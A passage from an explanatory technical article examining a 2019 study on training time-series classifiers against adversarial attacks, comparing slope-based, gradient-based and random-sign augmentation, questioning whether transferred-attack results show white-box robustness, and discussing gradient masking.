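so adding the slope to a series is roughly the same as replacing each reading with the value one unit of time later. *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (2021) uses the same expansion for images, where adding a multiple of the spatial derivative moves the picture slightly to one side.

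The approximation is very good for a smooth series. Adding the slope per reading to the wave with three cycles in 300 readings shifts the wave by 0.999 of a reading and enlarges it by 0.2%. A shift like this should preserve the label, because a gesture is the same if the recording starts a moment later, and a diatom's outline is the same wherever the tracing begins.

Training a network to ignore small shifts is an old idea. *Invariant backpropagation* (2015) describes tangent backpropagation, a method by Simard and colleagues. It computes the direction in which a small transformation moves an input, then adds a term to the training loss to make the network insensitive to movement in that direction. For a shift in time, this direction is the slope of the series. In-Clamp-Grad can be seen as a way to pursue the same goal with less computation, using extra data instead of an extra loss term.

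This explains the steady clean accuracy well, but it doesn't easily explain the gains under attack, because the ResNet in the undefended baseline is already insensitive to most small shifts in time, thanks to its sliding filters and pooling layer. The 2018 review *Deep learning for time series classification*, a separate work from the thesis of the same name, reports that convolutional networks could find a distinctive shape wherever it appeared in a series.

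The problem can be put more exactly. If a series moves by a small time τ, the chain rule gives the change in the loss as

τ · (g₁ · dz₁/dt + g₂ · dz₂/dt + … + gₙ · dzₙ/dt)

where g is the loss gradient. For a network that ignores shifts completely, the loss does not change, so the sum must be zero. An FGSM step, by contrast, makes the corresponding sum as large as the budget allows. A pure time shift therefore contains none of the direction that an attacker uses, and a network of this kind would learn almost nothing from it that it had not already learned from the original series.

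In-Sign-Grad almost never produces a pure time shift, and In-Clamp-Grad doesn't when the clamp takes effect. Moving a reading by a fixed amount is like shifting it in time by that amount divided by the slope, so steep parts of the series shift a little and gentle parts shift a lot. This is closer to stretching the time axis unevenly, which sliding filters and pooling do not cancel out.

Iwana and Uchida (2020), in *An empirical survey of data augmentation for time series classification*, compared twelve ways of altering training data on 128 datasets from the archive, using several networks, including a ResNet with the same filter sizes. Window warping, which stretches or compresses a random tenth of the series, raised the ResNet's average clean accuracy from 81.4% to 82.3%. None of the other eleven methods gave that network a statistically significant gain. Warping the whole time axis lowered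 its accuracy to 79.6%, and Iwana and Uchida think their settings distorted the series too much. Their results suggest that mild stretching does not reduce clean accuracy, but they did not test whether it helps against attacks.

If time shifts alone can't explain the gains, some of the improvement may come from the distortions that clamping and taking signs introduce. Some may also come from retraining itself, since the altered test series were designed to target the original network's weights.

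### Full-sized steps on flat stretches

The sign function may also explain the differences between the two methods. In-Sign-Grad takes the same step for a slope of 0.005 as for a slope of 0.5. On a flat stretch the true slope is close to zero, so the computed sign depends on noise in the readings or small errors in the fitted curve, and the method makes a full-sized change in an arbitrary direction. Because the fitted curve is smooth, its slope probably keeps the same sign for several readings in a row, so whole sections of a flat stretch would move up or down together.

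FGSM moves flat readings as far as steep ones, which could be harmless or even useful in training. The 2018 review examined which parts of a series mattered to two convolutional networks on GunPoint, a dataset that tracks the hand of an actor who either draws a replica gun or points a finger. Both networks relied on points where the series was changing quickly and ignored the flat parts, so altering the flat parts should leave the class recognisable. A classifier trained on FGSM samples may therefore learn to disregard disturbances there. In-Clamp-Grad leaves flat stretches nearly untouched if the unit of time is one reading, so its samples would teach the classifier much less about such disturbances.

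The cricket results fit this account if the umpire's wrist is still for part of each recording. The gesture datasets fit it less well, because they also record acceleration but In-Sign-Grad had no advantage on them under BIM. Results on outlines are also inconsistent. In-Clamp-Grad was ahead by 12.5 points under BIM on 50Words but behind by 1.0 on Adiac.

Iwana and Uchida point out that adding noise to training data, known as jittering, assumes that noise is normal for that kind of series. They consider this plausible for sensors and audio but not for outlines, such as those in Adiac. If In-Sign-Grad acts like jittering on flat stretches, it should reduce clean accuracy most on outlines and least on sound recordings. The one-point loss on Adiac fits this prediction, but clean accuracy rose on 50Words, and the largest loss was on InsectWingbeatSound, which is audio.

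In Iwana and Uchida's own tests, jittering reduced the ResNet's average accuracy from 81.4% to 80.9%, which was not a statistically significant change. Their noise was milder than In-Sign-Grad's steps. Its standard deviation was 1.5% of the data's range, whereas a step drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.33 is typically about 3% of the six-unit range that Sarkar and colleagues report.

One could test the flat-stretch explanation by measuring the share of nearly flat readings in each dataset and checking whether In-Sign-Grad does better where that share is high. Restricting its steps to the flat readings, or to the steep ones, would then show which produce the gain.

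## Samples built from the classifier's output gradient, and the random-sign control

The slope methods use no information about the classifier, so their steps raise the loss at some readings and lower it at others. Out-Sign-Grad, another method in the 2019 study, takes the direction of each step from a classifier's output gradient and uses the slope only for the size. Sarkar and colleagues call this method white-box because making the training samples requires access to a network's gradients. The label does not describe how they tested the result. Their control, Rand-Grad, keeps the step sizes and picks the signs at random.

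### The same step sizes with different signs

Both methods start from the size of the clamped slope at each reading:

cᵢ = |clamp(dzᵢ/dt, −β, β)|, with β = 0.33

They then differ only in the sign of the step:

Out-Sign-Grad: z′ᵢ = zᵢ + cᵢ · sign(∂y/∂zᵢ)

Rand-Grad: z′ᵢ = zᵢ + cᵢ · rᵢ

Here y is an output of the classifier, and each rᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

In-Clamp-Grad fits the same pattern, because adding the clamped slope means taking a step of size cᵢ in the slope's direction. In-Clamp-Grad, Out-Sign-Grad and Rand-Grad therefore move each reading by the same amount and differ only in the signs, which makes comparing them a fairly clean experiment.

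Out-Sign-Grad is close to FGSM with a separate budget for each reading. If reading i may move by at most cᵢ, the linearised loss rises most when that reading moves by cᵢ times the sign of its loss gradient, by the same reasoning that justifies FGSM. Out-Sign-Grad takes this step if the output gradient has the same signs as the loss gradient, and whether the signs match depends on which output is chosen.

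The next example uses the seven readings from the slope-method example and an invented classifier that chooses between classes A and B. The true class is A, and the score of A minus the score of B is −z₁ + 2z₂ − z₃ + z₄ + 2z₅ − z₆ + z₇. For the original series this difference is 0.66, so the probability of A is 0.659 and the classifier correctly chooses A. The table uses the gradient of B's probability, which points in the direction that increases the loss.

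| Time point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reading | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| Step size cᵢ | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.255 | 0.330 | 0.100 | 0.330 |
| Sign of the gradient of B's probability | + | − | + | − | − | + | − |
| Out-Sign-Grad sample | 0.020 | 0.015 | −0.005 | −0.245 | 0.170 | 1.200 | 0.370 |
| One draw of random signs | − | + | + | + | − | − | + |
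| Rand-Grad sample | −0.020 | 0.025 | −0.005 | 0.265 | 0.170 | 1.000 | 1.030 |

Out-Sign-Grad lowers the score difference by 1.38, to −0.72. The probability of A falls to 0.327, and the classifier predicts B. The random signs in the table raise the difference slightly, to 0.71, so the prediction stays at A. Only about a quarter of the 128 possible sign patterns would make this classifier predict B. The slope's own signs, which In-Clamp-Grad uses, raise the difference to 1.12, making the example easier.

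The first three readings hardly move in any of these samples, because the series is flat there. This preserves the flat parts of the series but weakens Out-Sign-Grad's attack. The second reading has a weight of 2, as large as any in the classifier, but Out-Sign-Grad moves it by only 0.005. An FGSM step of 0.33 at every reading would lower the score difference by 2.97, more than twice as much as Out-Sign-Grad does.

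The study does not state its unit of time, and whether the flat parts of the real samples stayed flat depends on that unit. If the unit is the length of the whole series, Out-Sign-Grad is nearly a sign-gradient step of constant size.

### Results on the eight datasets

The table shows accuracy after training with each method. The attacked series are the published ones that Sarkar and colleagues used to test the slope methods.

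| Dataset | Out-Sign-Grad: clean | FGSM | BIM | Rand-Grad: clean | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CricketX | 79.5% | 72.3% | 72.1% | 78.2% | 41.5% | 31.0% |
| CricketZ | 81.8% | 42.8% | 37.2% | 76.9% | 34.9% | 28.0% |
| 50Words | 76.0% | 67.3% | 53.0% | 74.3% | 33.6% | 26.6% |
| UWaveGestureLibrary X | 79.2% | 71.2% | 55.1% | 76.3% | 56.5% | 34.1% |
| UWaveGestureLibrary Y | 67.1% | 58.0% | 47.4% | 65.0% | 35.2% | 17.6% |
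| InsectWingbeatSound | 53.5% | 39.1% | 38.1% | 48.4% | 26.1% | 23.8% |
| Adiac | 83.6% | 45.3% | 25.8% | 81.1% | 17.1% | 11.8% |
| TwoLeadECG | 100.0% | 62.0% | 31.7% | 99.7% | 17.4% | 6.9% |
| *Average* | 77.6% | 57.2% | 45.0% | 75.0% | 32.8% | 22.5% |

Out-Sign-Grad did far better than any method built from the slope alone. Its average accuracy under FGSM was 57.2%, compared with 20.8% for the undefended network and 31% to 32% for the slope methods. It recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost to FGSM and about half of the accuracy lost to BIM. On CricketX, the retrained classifier lost only seven points of accuracy under either attack.

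It also improved accuracy under attack on the two datasets where the slope methods achieved almost nothing. On Adiac, the number of series classified correctly after FGSM rose from 12 to 177 out of 391. On TwoLeadECG, accuracy under FGSM rose from 5.3% to 62.0%, but accuracy under BIM reached only 31.7%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

The control shows that the signs account for most of this effect. Out-Sign-Grad beat Rand-Grad on every dataset, by 8 to 45 points under FGSM and 9 to 41 under BIM. Both methods use the same step sizes, so the amount of alteration cannot explain the gap.

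Rand-Grad averaged 32.8% accuracy under FGSM, slightly above the 31.3% of In-Clamp-Grad, which differs only in using the slope's signs instead of random ones. On average, then, the direction of the slope improved accuracy under attack no more than a random sign at each reading did. The study's spectral method, which alters some of a series's frequency components and changes its total energy by at most 1.25%, averaged 29.3% under FGSM and 19.0% under BIM. All four methods that alter the data without a classifier's gradient were therefore within a few points of each other.

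That clustering suggests that almost any mild alteration can produce a gain of roughly ten points, or perhaps that just training a new network can. Retraining a network on the original series alone would distinguish these explanations, but the study did not include that control. Under FGSM, the output gradient added about 24 points more than random signs did.

### Why random signs are weak

Suppose that a series has n readings, that the loss gradient has the same size m at each of them, and that every step has size ε. If every step has the loss-raising sign, the linearised loss rises by εmn, as it does with FGSM. With random signs, the change is

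εm(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)

The average of this sum is zero, so random signs lower the loss as often as they raise it. Each rᵢ has variance 1 and the signs are independent, so the sum has variance n and a typical size of √n. The loss therefore typically rises or falls by εm√n, which is smaller by a factor of √n than the rise produced by the gradient's signs.

CricketX has 300 readings per series. If a gradient-sign step raised the loss by 3, a random-sign step of the same size would typically raise or lower it by about 0.17, which is 3 divided by the square root of 300. To raise the loss even half as much as the gradient-sign step, the random step would need at least 225 of its 300 signs to match the gradient's, and the probability of that is below 10⁻¹⁶.

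*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved a similar result for the distance needed to change a label. For a linear classifier with d input values, noise in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the shortest change that causes an error. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already found this factor for linear classifiers and uniform random noise. The 2016 paper extended it to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary, the surface where the label changes, curves only slightly. Its predictions closely matched measurements on several image networks.

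Most series don't have equally important readings. In general the advantage of the right signs over random ones is

(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²), where aᵢ = cᵢ|gᵢ|

and gᵢ is the loss gradient at reading i. This ratio equals √n when all the aᵢ are equal and is smaller when a few of them dominate. In the seven-reading example it is 1.75 instead of √7, or 2.65, as if only about three readings mattered. If a 300-point series had just 30 steep readings, equally steep and equally important to the classifier, and was flat elsewhere, the ratio would be √30, or about 5.5. Taking the step sizes from the slope therefore narrows the gap between Out-Sign-Grad and Rand-Grad, because it concentrates the change on fewer readings.

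A step can raise the loss more than random signs do even if some of its signs are wrong. If a share q of the signs is right and all readings matter equally, the loss rises on average by εmn(2q − 1). With 60% of 300 signs right, the rise is 60εm, about three and a half times the typical size of a random change. A gradient from a somewhat different network can therefore produce useful steps if its signs match the target network's moderately more often than chance. Fawzi and colleagues found a related effect for noise that is mostly random. They searched a random subspace, a limited set of directions, for the worst change within it. When the subspace had 1% as many dimensions as the input, that change needed to be only about ten times as long as the overall worst one.

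All of this treats the loss as linear, which is a rough approximation for steps of up to 0.33. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the approximation on networks made of many linear pieces. The straight line from an image to its FGSM version crossed many pieces, more than a line to a randomly altered image did. If the approximation held, the image and its FGSM version would lie on the same piece. The factor of √n is therefore useful for comparing the two kinds of step, but not for predicting the actual losses.

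A random-sign sample is usually about as hard to classify as the original, so the network learns little from it. Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument about zero-mean noise in general, and found in their own tests on images that random signs barely helped. The argument fits Out-Sign-Grad's lead over Rand-Grad, but the random-sign samples are too weak for their difficulty alone to explain Rand-Grad's 12-point improvement over the undefended network. Part of that improvement may come from retraining itself, as with the slope methods.

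### Where the ranking breaks down

On CricketZ, Out-Sign-Grad classified 167 of the 390 series correctly under FGSM, compared with 169 for In-Sign-Grad. Under BIM, it classified only nine more correctly than In-Sign-Grad. This is strange because Out-Sign-Grad did best on CricketX, which records another axis of the same gestures.

Accuracy under FGSM differed between CricketX and CricketZ by 4 to 7 points for In-Clamp-Grad, In-Sign-Grad and Rand-Grad, but by 29.5 points for Out-Sign-Grad. Under BIM, the gap for Out-Sign-Grad was 34.9 points. An unlucky training run on CricketZ, or a poor set of gradients, would explain this pattern better than a difference between the axes of the umpire's signal. If the vertical axis, for example, were harder to defend than a horizontal one, the other methods should show some sign of it. Comparing the datasets series by series cannot settle the question, because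 the recordings for the three axes are not aligned with one another, as the UCR Archive notes.

Further results from Sarkar and colleagues make a basic failure on CricketZ less likely. The spectral method alone reached 40.3% accuracy on CricketZ under FGSM and 33.1% under BIM. Adding Out-Sign-Grad raised these figures to 59.2% and 55.6%, and adding a feature-similarity term as well raised them to 66.4% and 66.2%, while clean accuracy stayed at 81.7%. On CricketX, the two additions together raised accuracy under FGSM by less than four points.

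Over all eight datasets, the full combination averaged 63.3% accuracy under FGSM and 52.5% under BIM, and CricketZ alone accounted for nearly half of the improvement over plain Out-Sign-Grad under both attacks. Sarkar and colleagues describe the improvement from these additions as progressive, which is true of the averages but not of every dataset. On TwoLeadECG, adding the spectral method lowered accuracy under BIM from 31.7% to 25.1%, and the feature-similarity term raised it only to 30.4%.

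The other surprise is that random signs beat both slope methods on UWaveGestureLibrary X. Rand-Grad reached 56.5% under FGSM, about ten points above both, and 34.1% under BIM, 13 points above both. The test set has 3,582 series, so the choice of test examples can't plausibly explain gaps this large. But on UWaveGestureLibrary Y, which records another axis of the same gestures, Rand-Grad was level with the slope methods or slightly behind.

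Rand-Grad also did better than the slope methods on Adiac, with 67 series correct under FGSM against at most 25. On 50Words, which also consists of outlines, In-Clamp-Grad beat Rand-Grad under both attacks. That result does not fit the explanation that Rand-Grad's jagged samples resemble attacked series more than smooth, slope-built samples do, and that this matters most for smooth outlines. Without UWaveGestureLibrary X and Adiac, Rand-Grad's average under FGSM falls to 31.4%, below In-Clamp-Grad's 32.9% and In-Sign-Grad's 33.7%.

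Neither the CricketZ result nor the UWaveGestureLibrary X result repeated on a closely related dataset. The simplest explanation is that attacked accuracy varies considerably between training runs, perhaps by ten points or more, but this variation can't be measured from the study's single figures. Out-Sign-Grad's average lead is too large and consistent for such variation to cast doubt on it, but the ranking of the other methods on any single dataset deserves little weight.

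### Clean accuracy moved in opposite directions

Average clean accuracy rose by about 1.1 points with Out-Sign-Grad and fell by about 1.5 with Rand-Grad. Out-Sign-Grad raised it on seven datasets and left it at 100% on TwoLeadECG. The largest gains were 2.9 points on InsectWingbeatSound and 2.8 on 50Words. Chance differences between training runs might explain either gain, though the first is harder to explain this way. The rises across seven datasets are better evidence than any one gain. If each change were equally likely to be a rise or a fall, seven rises out of seven would happen about once in 128 tries, or somewhat more often in practice because some of the datasets share a source.

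Rand-Grad lowered clean accuracy on every dataset except 50Words. The largest loss was 4.6 points on CricketZ, or 18 fewer series classified correctly. Earlier results for the same network design suggest that two runs typically differ by one or two points, so a change of random seed probably doesn't explain a loss this large.

The signs matter here too, since In-Clamp-Grad used the same step sizes and slightly raised clean accuracy. Its steps have the same sign along a whole rising or falling stretch, which keeps the stretch fairly smooth. Random signs push neighbouring readings in opposite directions about half the time, and on a steep stretch this can change the gap between them by up to 0.66 standard deviations. Real recordings of gestures or outlines rarely look like that. A network trained on such samples may learn to ignore fine detail that it needs for ordinary series.

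The reason Out-Sign-Grad avoided the same drawback is less clear. Its signs can also change between readings, but they follow the features that the classifier uses, whereas random signs disturb detail whether or not it is useful.

### Which output, and which direction

Sarkar and colleagues say that moving a series along the sign of the output gradient maximises the loss. They don't say which output they differentiate, and whether their claim is true depends on that choice.

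| Quantity differentiated | Effect on the loss of a small step along the gradient's sign |
|---|---|
| Probability of the true class | Lowers it |
| Probability of a wrong class | Raises it if there are two classes; can do either if there are more |
| Sum of all the softmax probabilities | None, because the gradient is zero |
| Score of the true class | Can lower or raise it |
| Sum of all the scores | Can lower or raise it |
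| The loss itself | Raises it |

If "output" means the probability of the true class, which is the most natural reading, the method moves the sample in the opposite of the intended direction, as in the earlier example with four readings. It then needs a minus sign to work as described in the study. Adding that minus sign, or using the loss instead of the output, gives the same signs as FGSM.

An easy coding mistake is to take the gradient of the sum of the softmax probabilities. These add up to 1 for every input, so changing the input cannot change their sum. In PyTorch, the neural-network library that Sarkar and colleagues cite, the function *torch.autograd.grad* returns a sum of the gradients of all the outputs, weighted by values the programmer supplies. If every weight is 1, the result for softmax outputs is zero apart from rounding errors. The sign function would then turn those errors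 into steps of full size cᵢ in meaningless directions, and leave a reading unchanged wherever the result is exactly zero.

Out-Sign-Grad's signs are unlikely to have come from rounding errors, because it should then have performed about as well as Rand-Grad, and it did 24 points better under FGSM. The results don't as easily rule out that the signs came from the gradient of the true class's probability, which carries real information about the classifier but points the wrong way.

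Research on corrupted training data indicates how much the direction could matter. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) studies attacks that alter training examples but keep their labels, to make the trained classifier worse. Some alterations push an example towards a wrong class. Others, which the paper calls hypocritical, lower the loss, making the example easier for an ordinary classifier. Easier examples can do harm because a network may come to depend on the added hints, which are missing from ordinary test data.

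*Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) compares the two directions mathematically in a simplified classification problem, where someone alters the training data and the defender then uses adversarial training. If the alterations raise the loss and are at most twice the defender's perturbation budget, the resulting classifier can still be robust. If they lower the loss, the same budget yields a classifier that is not robust. For linear classifiers, this result is identical to that of ordinary training on clean data, so the defence provides no benefit.

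These findings do not transfer directly to Out-Sign-Grad, which keeps the original series alongside the altered copies and does not use adversarial training. With the originals present, loss-lowering copies would probably do less damage. They might even be useful in another role, since *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend* (2022) uses loss-lowering changes, which it calls inverse adversaries, to improve adversarial training. In one version, all examples of a class share a single change, which the procedure updates throughout training to lower the loss on most of them.

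On balance, the large gains under attack suggest that Sarkar and colleagues did move their samples in the direction that raises the loss, since training on copies that a classifier finds easier should do little to help it resist changes designed to mislead it. This is an inference from the results, though, and retraining itself could account for part of the gains.

The direction could be checked directly, with little computation, by running the network that supplied the gradients on the original and altered training series and comparing the losses. If the altered series have the higher loss, the direction is as the study describes. TwoLeadECG would be the easiest dataset to start with, because the gradients of its two class probabilities are exact opposites and only one of them can raise the loss.

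## Do the reported gains show white-box robustness?

The reported gains do not show white-box robustness, because Sarkar and colleagues tested their classifiers on series that other researchers had altered to fool a different network. The results measure accuracy under a transferred attack, and accuracy under a white-box attack could be much lower.

### Whose gradients the attack used

In the first version of their paper, Sarkar and colleagues state that they tested their models on the altered datasets published by Ismail Fawaz and colleagues. Those alterations came from the gradients of an undefended ResNet. In the final version, they write only that they evaluated the trained network on standard attacks, and they cite the same source. The main accuracies are the same in both versions, which would hardly be possible if they had run new attacks on their retrained networks.

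The study's use of "white-box" can mislead readers because, for Out-Sign-Grad, it describes how the researchers made the training samples, not how they attacked the trained classifier.

An attacker with full knowledge of a retrained classifier could use the published series and try stronger attacks wherever the series failed. The reported accuracies are therefore upper limits on accuracy against such an attacker with the same budget. For Out-Sign-Grad, the limit averages 45.0%, and the true accuracy could be anywhere below that.

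A network can be much less accurate under white-box attack than on samples made with an ordinarily trained copy. Such samples barely lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained image network, but PGD on its own gradients nearly halved it. Samples made with a second network trained the same way also lowered its accuracy considerably. Anyone who has read the 2019 study could therefore train their own Out-Sign-Grad network and use it to make samples against the original, without needing the original's weights.

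Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined cascade adversarial training, a method closer to Out-Sign-Grad. Its designers trained one network, attacked it with an iterative method, and trained a second network on the original data, the resulting samples and single-step samples. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.015 for pixel values from 0 to 1, the second network kept about 15% accuracy under a strong white-box attack. PGD adversarial training gave more than 70% at the same budget. Time series may behave differently, but this result gives little reason to expect that fixed samples from an earlier network will protect a new one against attacks that use its own gradients.

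### An undefended network on the same series

An undefended network can keep some accuracy on the published series because the attack targeted another network. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues measured this with a fully convolutional network (FCN), which they trained on the same unaltered series as the ResNet. Over all 85 datasets, the FCN's accuracy fell by 38.2 percentage points under FGSM and 42.8 under BIM. The ResNet's accuracy fell by 43.2 points under FGSM and, based on the accuracies listed for each dataset, by 55.9 under BIM (the paper gives 56.89).

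BIM lost more of its effect than FGSM in the transfer, probably because BIM's repeated steps tailor the alteration to one network. In the full results listed with Ismail Fawaz and colleagues' code, FGSM did more damage than BIM on only 4 datasets for the ResNet but 17 for the FCN.

On CricketX, the undefended FCN scored 43.8% under FGSM and 34.1% under BIM. The ResNet trained with In-Clamp-Grad scored 44.4% and 31.3%, so the defended network did no better overall than an undefended network of another design. The next table gives the same comparison for all eight datasets. Its last two columns leave out 50Words and InsectWingbeatSound.

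| Network | Clean | FGSM | BIM | FGSM, six datasets | BIM, six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet (own gradients) | 76.5% | 20.8% | 11.2% | 21.9% | 10.8% |
| Undefended FCN | 71.1% | 22.1% | 17.3% | 26.2% | 19.5% |
| ResNet with In-Clamp-Grad | 77.0% | 31.3% | 20.3% | 31.0% | 18.6% |
| ResNet with In-Sign-Grad | 76.6% | 31.9% | 20.6% | 32.4% | 20.8% |
| ResNet with Rand-Grad | 75.0% | 32.8% | 22.5% | 33.8% | 21.5% |
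| ResNet with Out-Sign-Grad | 77.6% | 57.2% | 45.0% | 58.6% | 44.9% |

The FCN classified the two omitted datasets poorly even before the attack. Its clean accuracy was 45.5% on 50Words and 39.3% on InsectWingbeatSound, 28 and 11 points below the ResNet's. On the other six datasets, the two networks' clean accuracies differed by no more than three points.

On those six datasets, the FCN's average under BIM is between those of the two slope methods, so the slope methods' gains under BIM are about as large as the gain from replacing one undefended network with another. Under FGSM, the slope methods still lead the FCN by about five or six points, so they may have a small effect of their own.

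Out-Sign-Grad, by contrast, beat the FCN on every dataset, by 7 to 60 points under FGSM and 11 to 44 under BIM. A change of network cannot explain these margins. Training on its samples clearly helps against alterations that target an undefended ResNet.

Part of the reason may be that the training samples resemble the test alterations. Computing Out-Sign-Grad's gradients requires a trained network, and the natural choice was an undefended ResNet of the same design. If one was used, both the training samples and the attacked test series follow the gradients of similar undefended networks. The retrained classifier would learn to resist the directions that fool those networks, but other directions could still fool it. The gain would then be large under the transferred attack and much smaller under a white-box attack.

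The FCN is an imperfect control because its design differs from the ResNet's. A new ResNet trained only on the original series would be a fairer control, but the study does not include one. Attacks usually transfer best between similar networks, so *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends a substitute as close to the target as possible. A retrained ResNet might therefore score lower than the FCN on the altered series, which would make the slope methods look somewhat better than they do in the table.

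### Baselines, repeats and test sizes

Sarkar and colleagues took the accuracies of the undefended networks from Ismail Fawaz and colleagues instead of training those networks themselves. Both groups used the same network design, but Ismail Fawaz and colleagues trained it with the default settings of the Adam optimiser, whereas Sarkar and colleagues set a learning rate of 0.0002 and added weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training. Some of the difference in accuracy between the defended and undefended networks may come from these settings rather than from the altered samples.

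Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024) show in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness* how much a missing control can matter. They retested five image augmentation methods, including MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. Earlier studies had credited several of these methods with improving robustness, but had always combined them with classical augmentations such as flips and rotations.

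Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues trained networks with each method alone and in combination, at ten proportions of augmented data. They also trained networks without augmentation, ran a new PGD attack against every network, and averaged three training runs. Networks trained with only MixUp or only CutMix were considerably less robust than those trained without augmentation. The classical changes accounted for the improvement. The proportion of augmented data also had a strong effect for several methods, but the 2019 time-series study reports no results for different proportions.

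The results come from single runs on small test sets, so small differences are weak evidence. On CricketX, half a percentage point is about two series, and the standard error of an accuracy near 79% is about two points. Sarkar and colleagues describe significant improvements in clean accuracy "for all cases" when they combine Out-Sign-Grad with another technique. The improvement is two series on CricketX, one each on CricketZ and Adiac, and none on TwoLeadECG, where the undefended network already had 100%. These small differences don't cast doubt on Out-Sign-Grad's lead under attack, which is well over a hundred series on CricketX.

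The size of the attack also favours the defence, since its budget of 0.1 is less than a third of the largest change in the training samples. Training on larger changes than one expects to meet makes sense, but the results cover only a single, fairly mild attack and do not show accuracy at larger budgets such as 0.2 or 0.33.

### Three add-ons and their changing labels

Besides the gradient-based samples, the two versions of the study include three further techniques.

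The first is a way of making samples from a series's frequencies. A Fourier transform splits the series into waves of different frequencies, and the method ranks these by strength. It leaves the strongest waves, which together carry 90% of the series's energy, unchanged, so the series keeps its general shape. It alters up to three quarters of the remaining waves in groups of three, moving a quarter of the middle wave's strength to each of the other two. An inverse transform then turns the result back into a series. The main text prints a plus sign where the middle wave should lose strength, but the calculation in the appendix uses a minus.

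Discretisation, the rounding of values to a few levels, appears only in the first version. If a classifier also discretises its inputs when in use, rounding can erase a small change. A change of 0.1 has no effect unless it pushes a reading past the boundary between two levels.

The feature-similarity loss changes the training objective instead of the data. Let g(z) be the list of features that the network computes from a series z, scaled to length 1. The method adds this term to the cross-entropy loss:

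‖g(z) − g(z′)‖² + α − ‖g(z) − g(w′)‖²

Here z′ is an altered copy of z, and w′ is an altered copy of a series from another class. Lowering the term pulls the features of z and z′ together and pushes those of z and w′ apart. In the usual form of this loss, α sets a margin, and the loss becomes zero once the other class is far enough away. The printed formula has no such cut-off, so α is a constant that does not affect training.

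Nearly identical results appear under different labels in the two versions. In the first, Sarkar and colleagues report 29.1% accuracy on TwoLeadECG under BIM and 79.3% clean accuracy on Adiac for discretised In-Clamp-Grad samples. In the final version, they give the same two figures for In-Clamp-Grad with the feature-similarity loss and no longer mention discretisation. Average accuracy under BIM for In-Clamp-Grad is 25.4% in the first version and 25.5% in the final one. For In-Sign-Grad, it is 23.7% and 24.6%.

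The labels on the study's best results also changed between versions. In the first version, the averages of 63.3% under FGSM and 52.5% under BIM are listed for Out-Sign-Grad with both spectral samples and the feature-similarity loss. In the final version, the same averages are listed for Out-Sign-Grad with the feature-similarity loss alone. The change may correct an earlier description, or the final labels may be wrong. Either way, the published figures don't show how much each add-on contributed.

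### Gradient masking

The obvious next step would be to attack the retrained classifiers with their own gradients. A high score would not show white-box robustness either, because gradient masking can prevent the attack from finding inputs that still fool a classifier.

Athalye and colleagues made this problem widely known. They examined nine defences accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2018 whose designers claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking caused by the defence's design. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

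The seven defences interfered with gradients in three ways. Some used operations that have no useful derivative, such as rounding. Others changed the input or the network at random, so a gradient from one random draw was wrong for the next. A third group ran inputs through so many stages of computation that the gradients vanished or exploded.

Thermometer encoding, a form of discretisation that Sarkar and colleagues cite in the first version of their paper, belongs to the first group. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that mark which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, under an attack they built for the encoding.

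Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's output, but a smooth approximation of it to compute gradients. Accuracy fell to 0% at the same budget and to 1% at about half of it. The designers had reported 80% accuracy when they combined the encoding with adversarial training, but the new attack reduced this to 30%. That is worse than the 47% from adversarial training alone, probably because the designers had trained against their own, weaker attack.

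A clue was already present in the designers' results. Transferred samples had lowered the accuracy of the 80% network to 67%, doing more damage than the designers' own white-box attack. Athalye and colleagues list this among several signs of gradient masking:

- A single-step attack does more damage than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the gradients does more damage than a white-box attack.
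- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not increase the damage.

The combination of Out-Sign-Grad and feature similarity shows the first sign of gradient masking on CricketX, where accuracy was higher under BIM (76.4%) than under FGSM (75.9%). In a white-box test, this would be a reason to suspect the attack. It means little in a transferred test, because BIM often loses its advantage there, as it did on the FCN. Gradient masking also cannot have inflated the study's main results, because the test series were made without the retrained classifiers' gradients.

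Masking can also arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read marks on ballots, describes networks so confident that their two output probabilities were exactly 1 and 0. Limited numerical precision then made the gradients zero, which a modified loss fixed. The same could happen with a time-series classifier for an easy dataset such as TwoLeadECG.

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier by reinforcement learning, in which the network picks a label, partly at random, and receives a reward if the label is correct. Under 250 steps of PGD, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 55.8%, compared with 5.0% for an ordinarily trained network. The attack made little progress because the gradients kept changing direction from one step to the next.

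Samples transferred from the ordinary network reduced the new classifier's accuracy to 8.3%. Under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, the two networks scored 12.0% and 11.6%. Zou and colleagues conclude that their training method disrupts the search for adversarial samples without removing them, and recommend combining it with adversarial training. A sound test needs both transferred and white-box attacks, because the transferred attack exposed a weakness here that PGD had missed, while the white-box attack was far stronger against the network of Mądry and colleagues.

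### What a sound test requires

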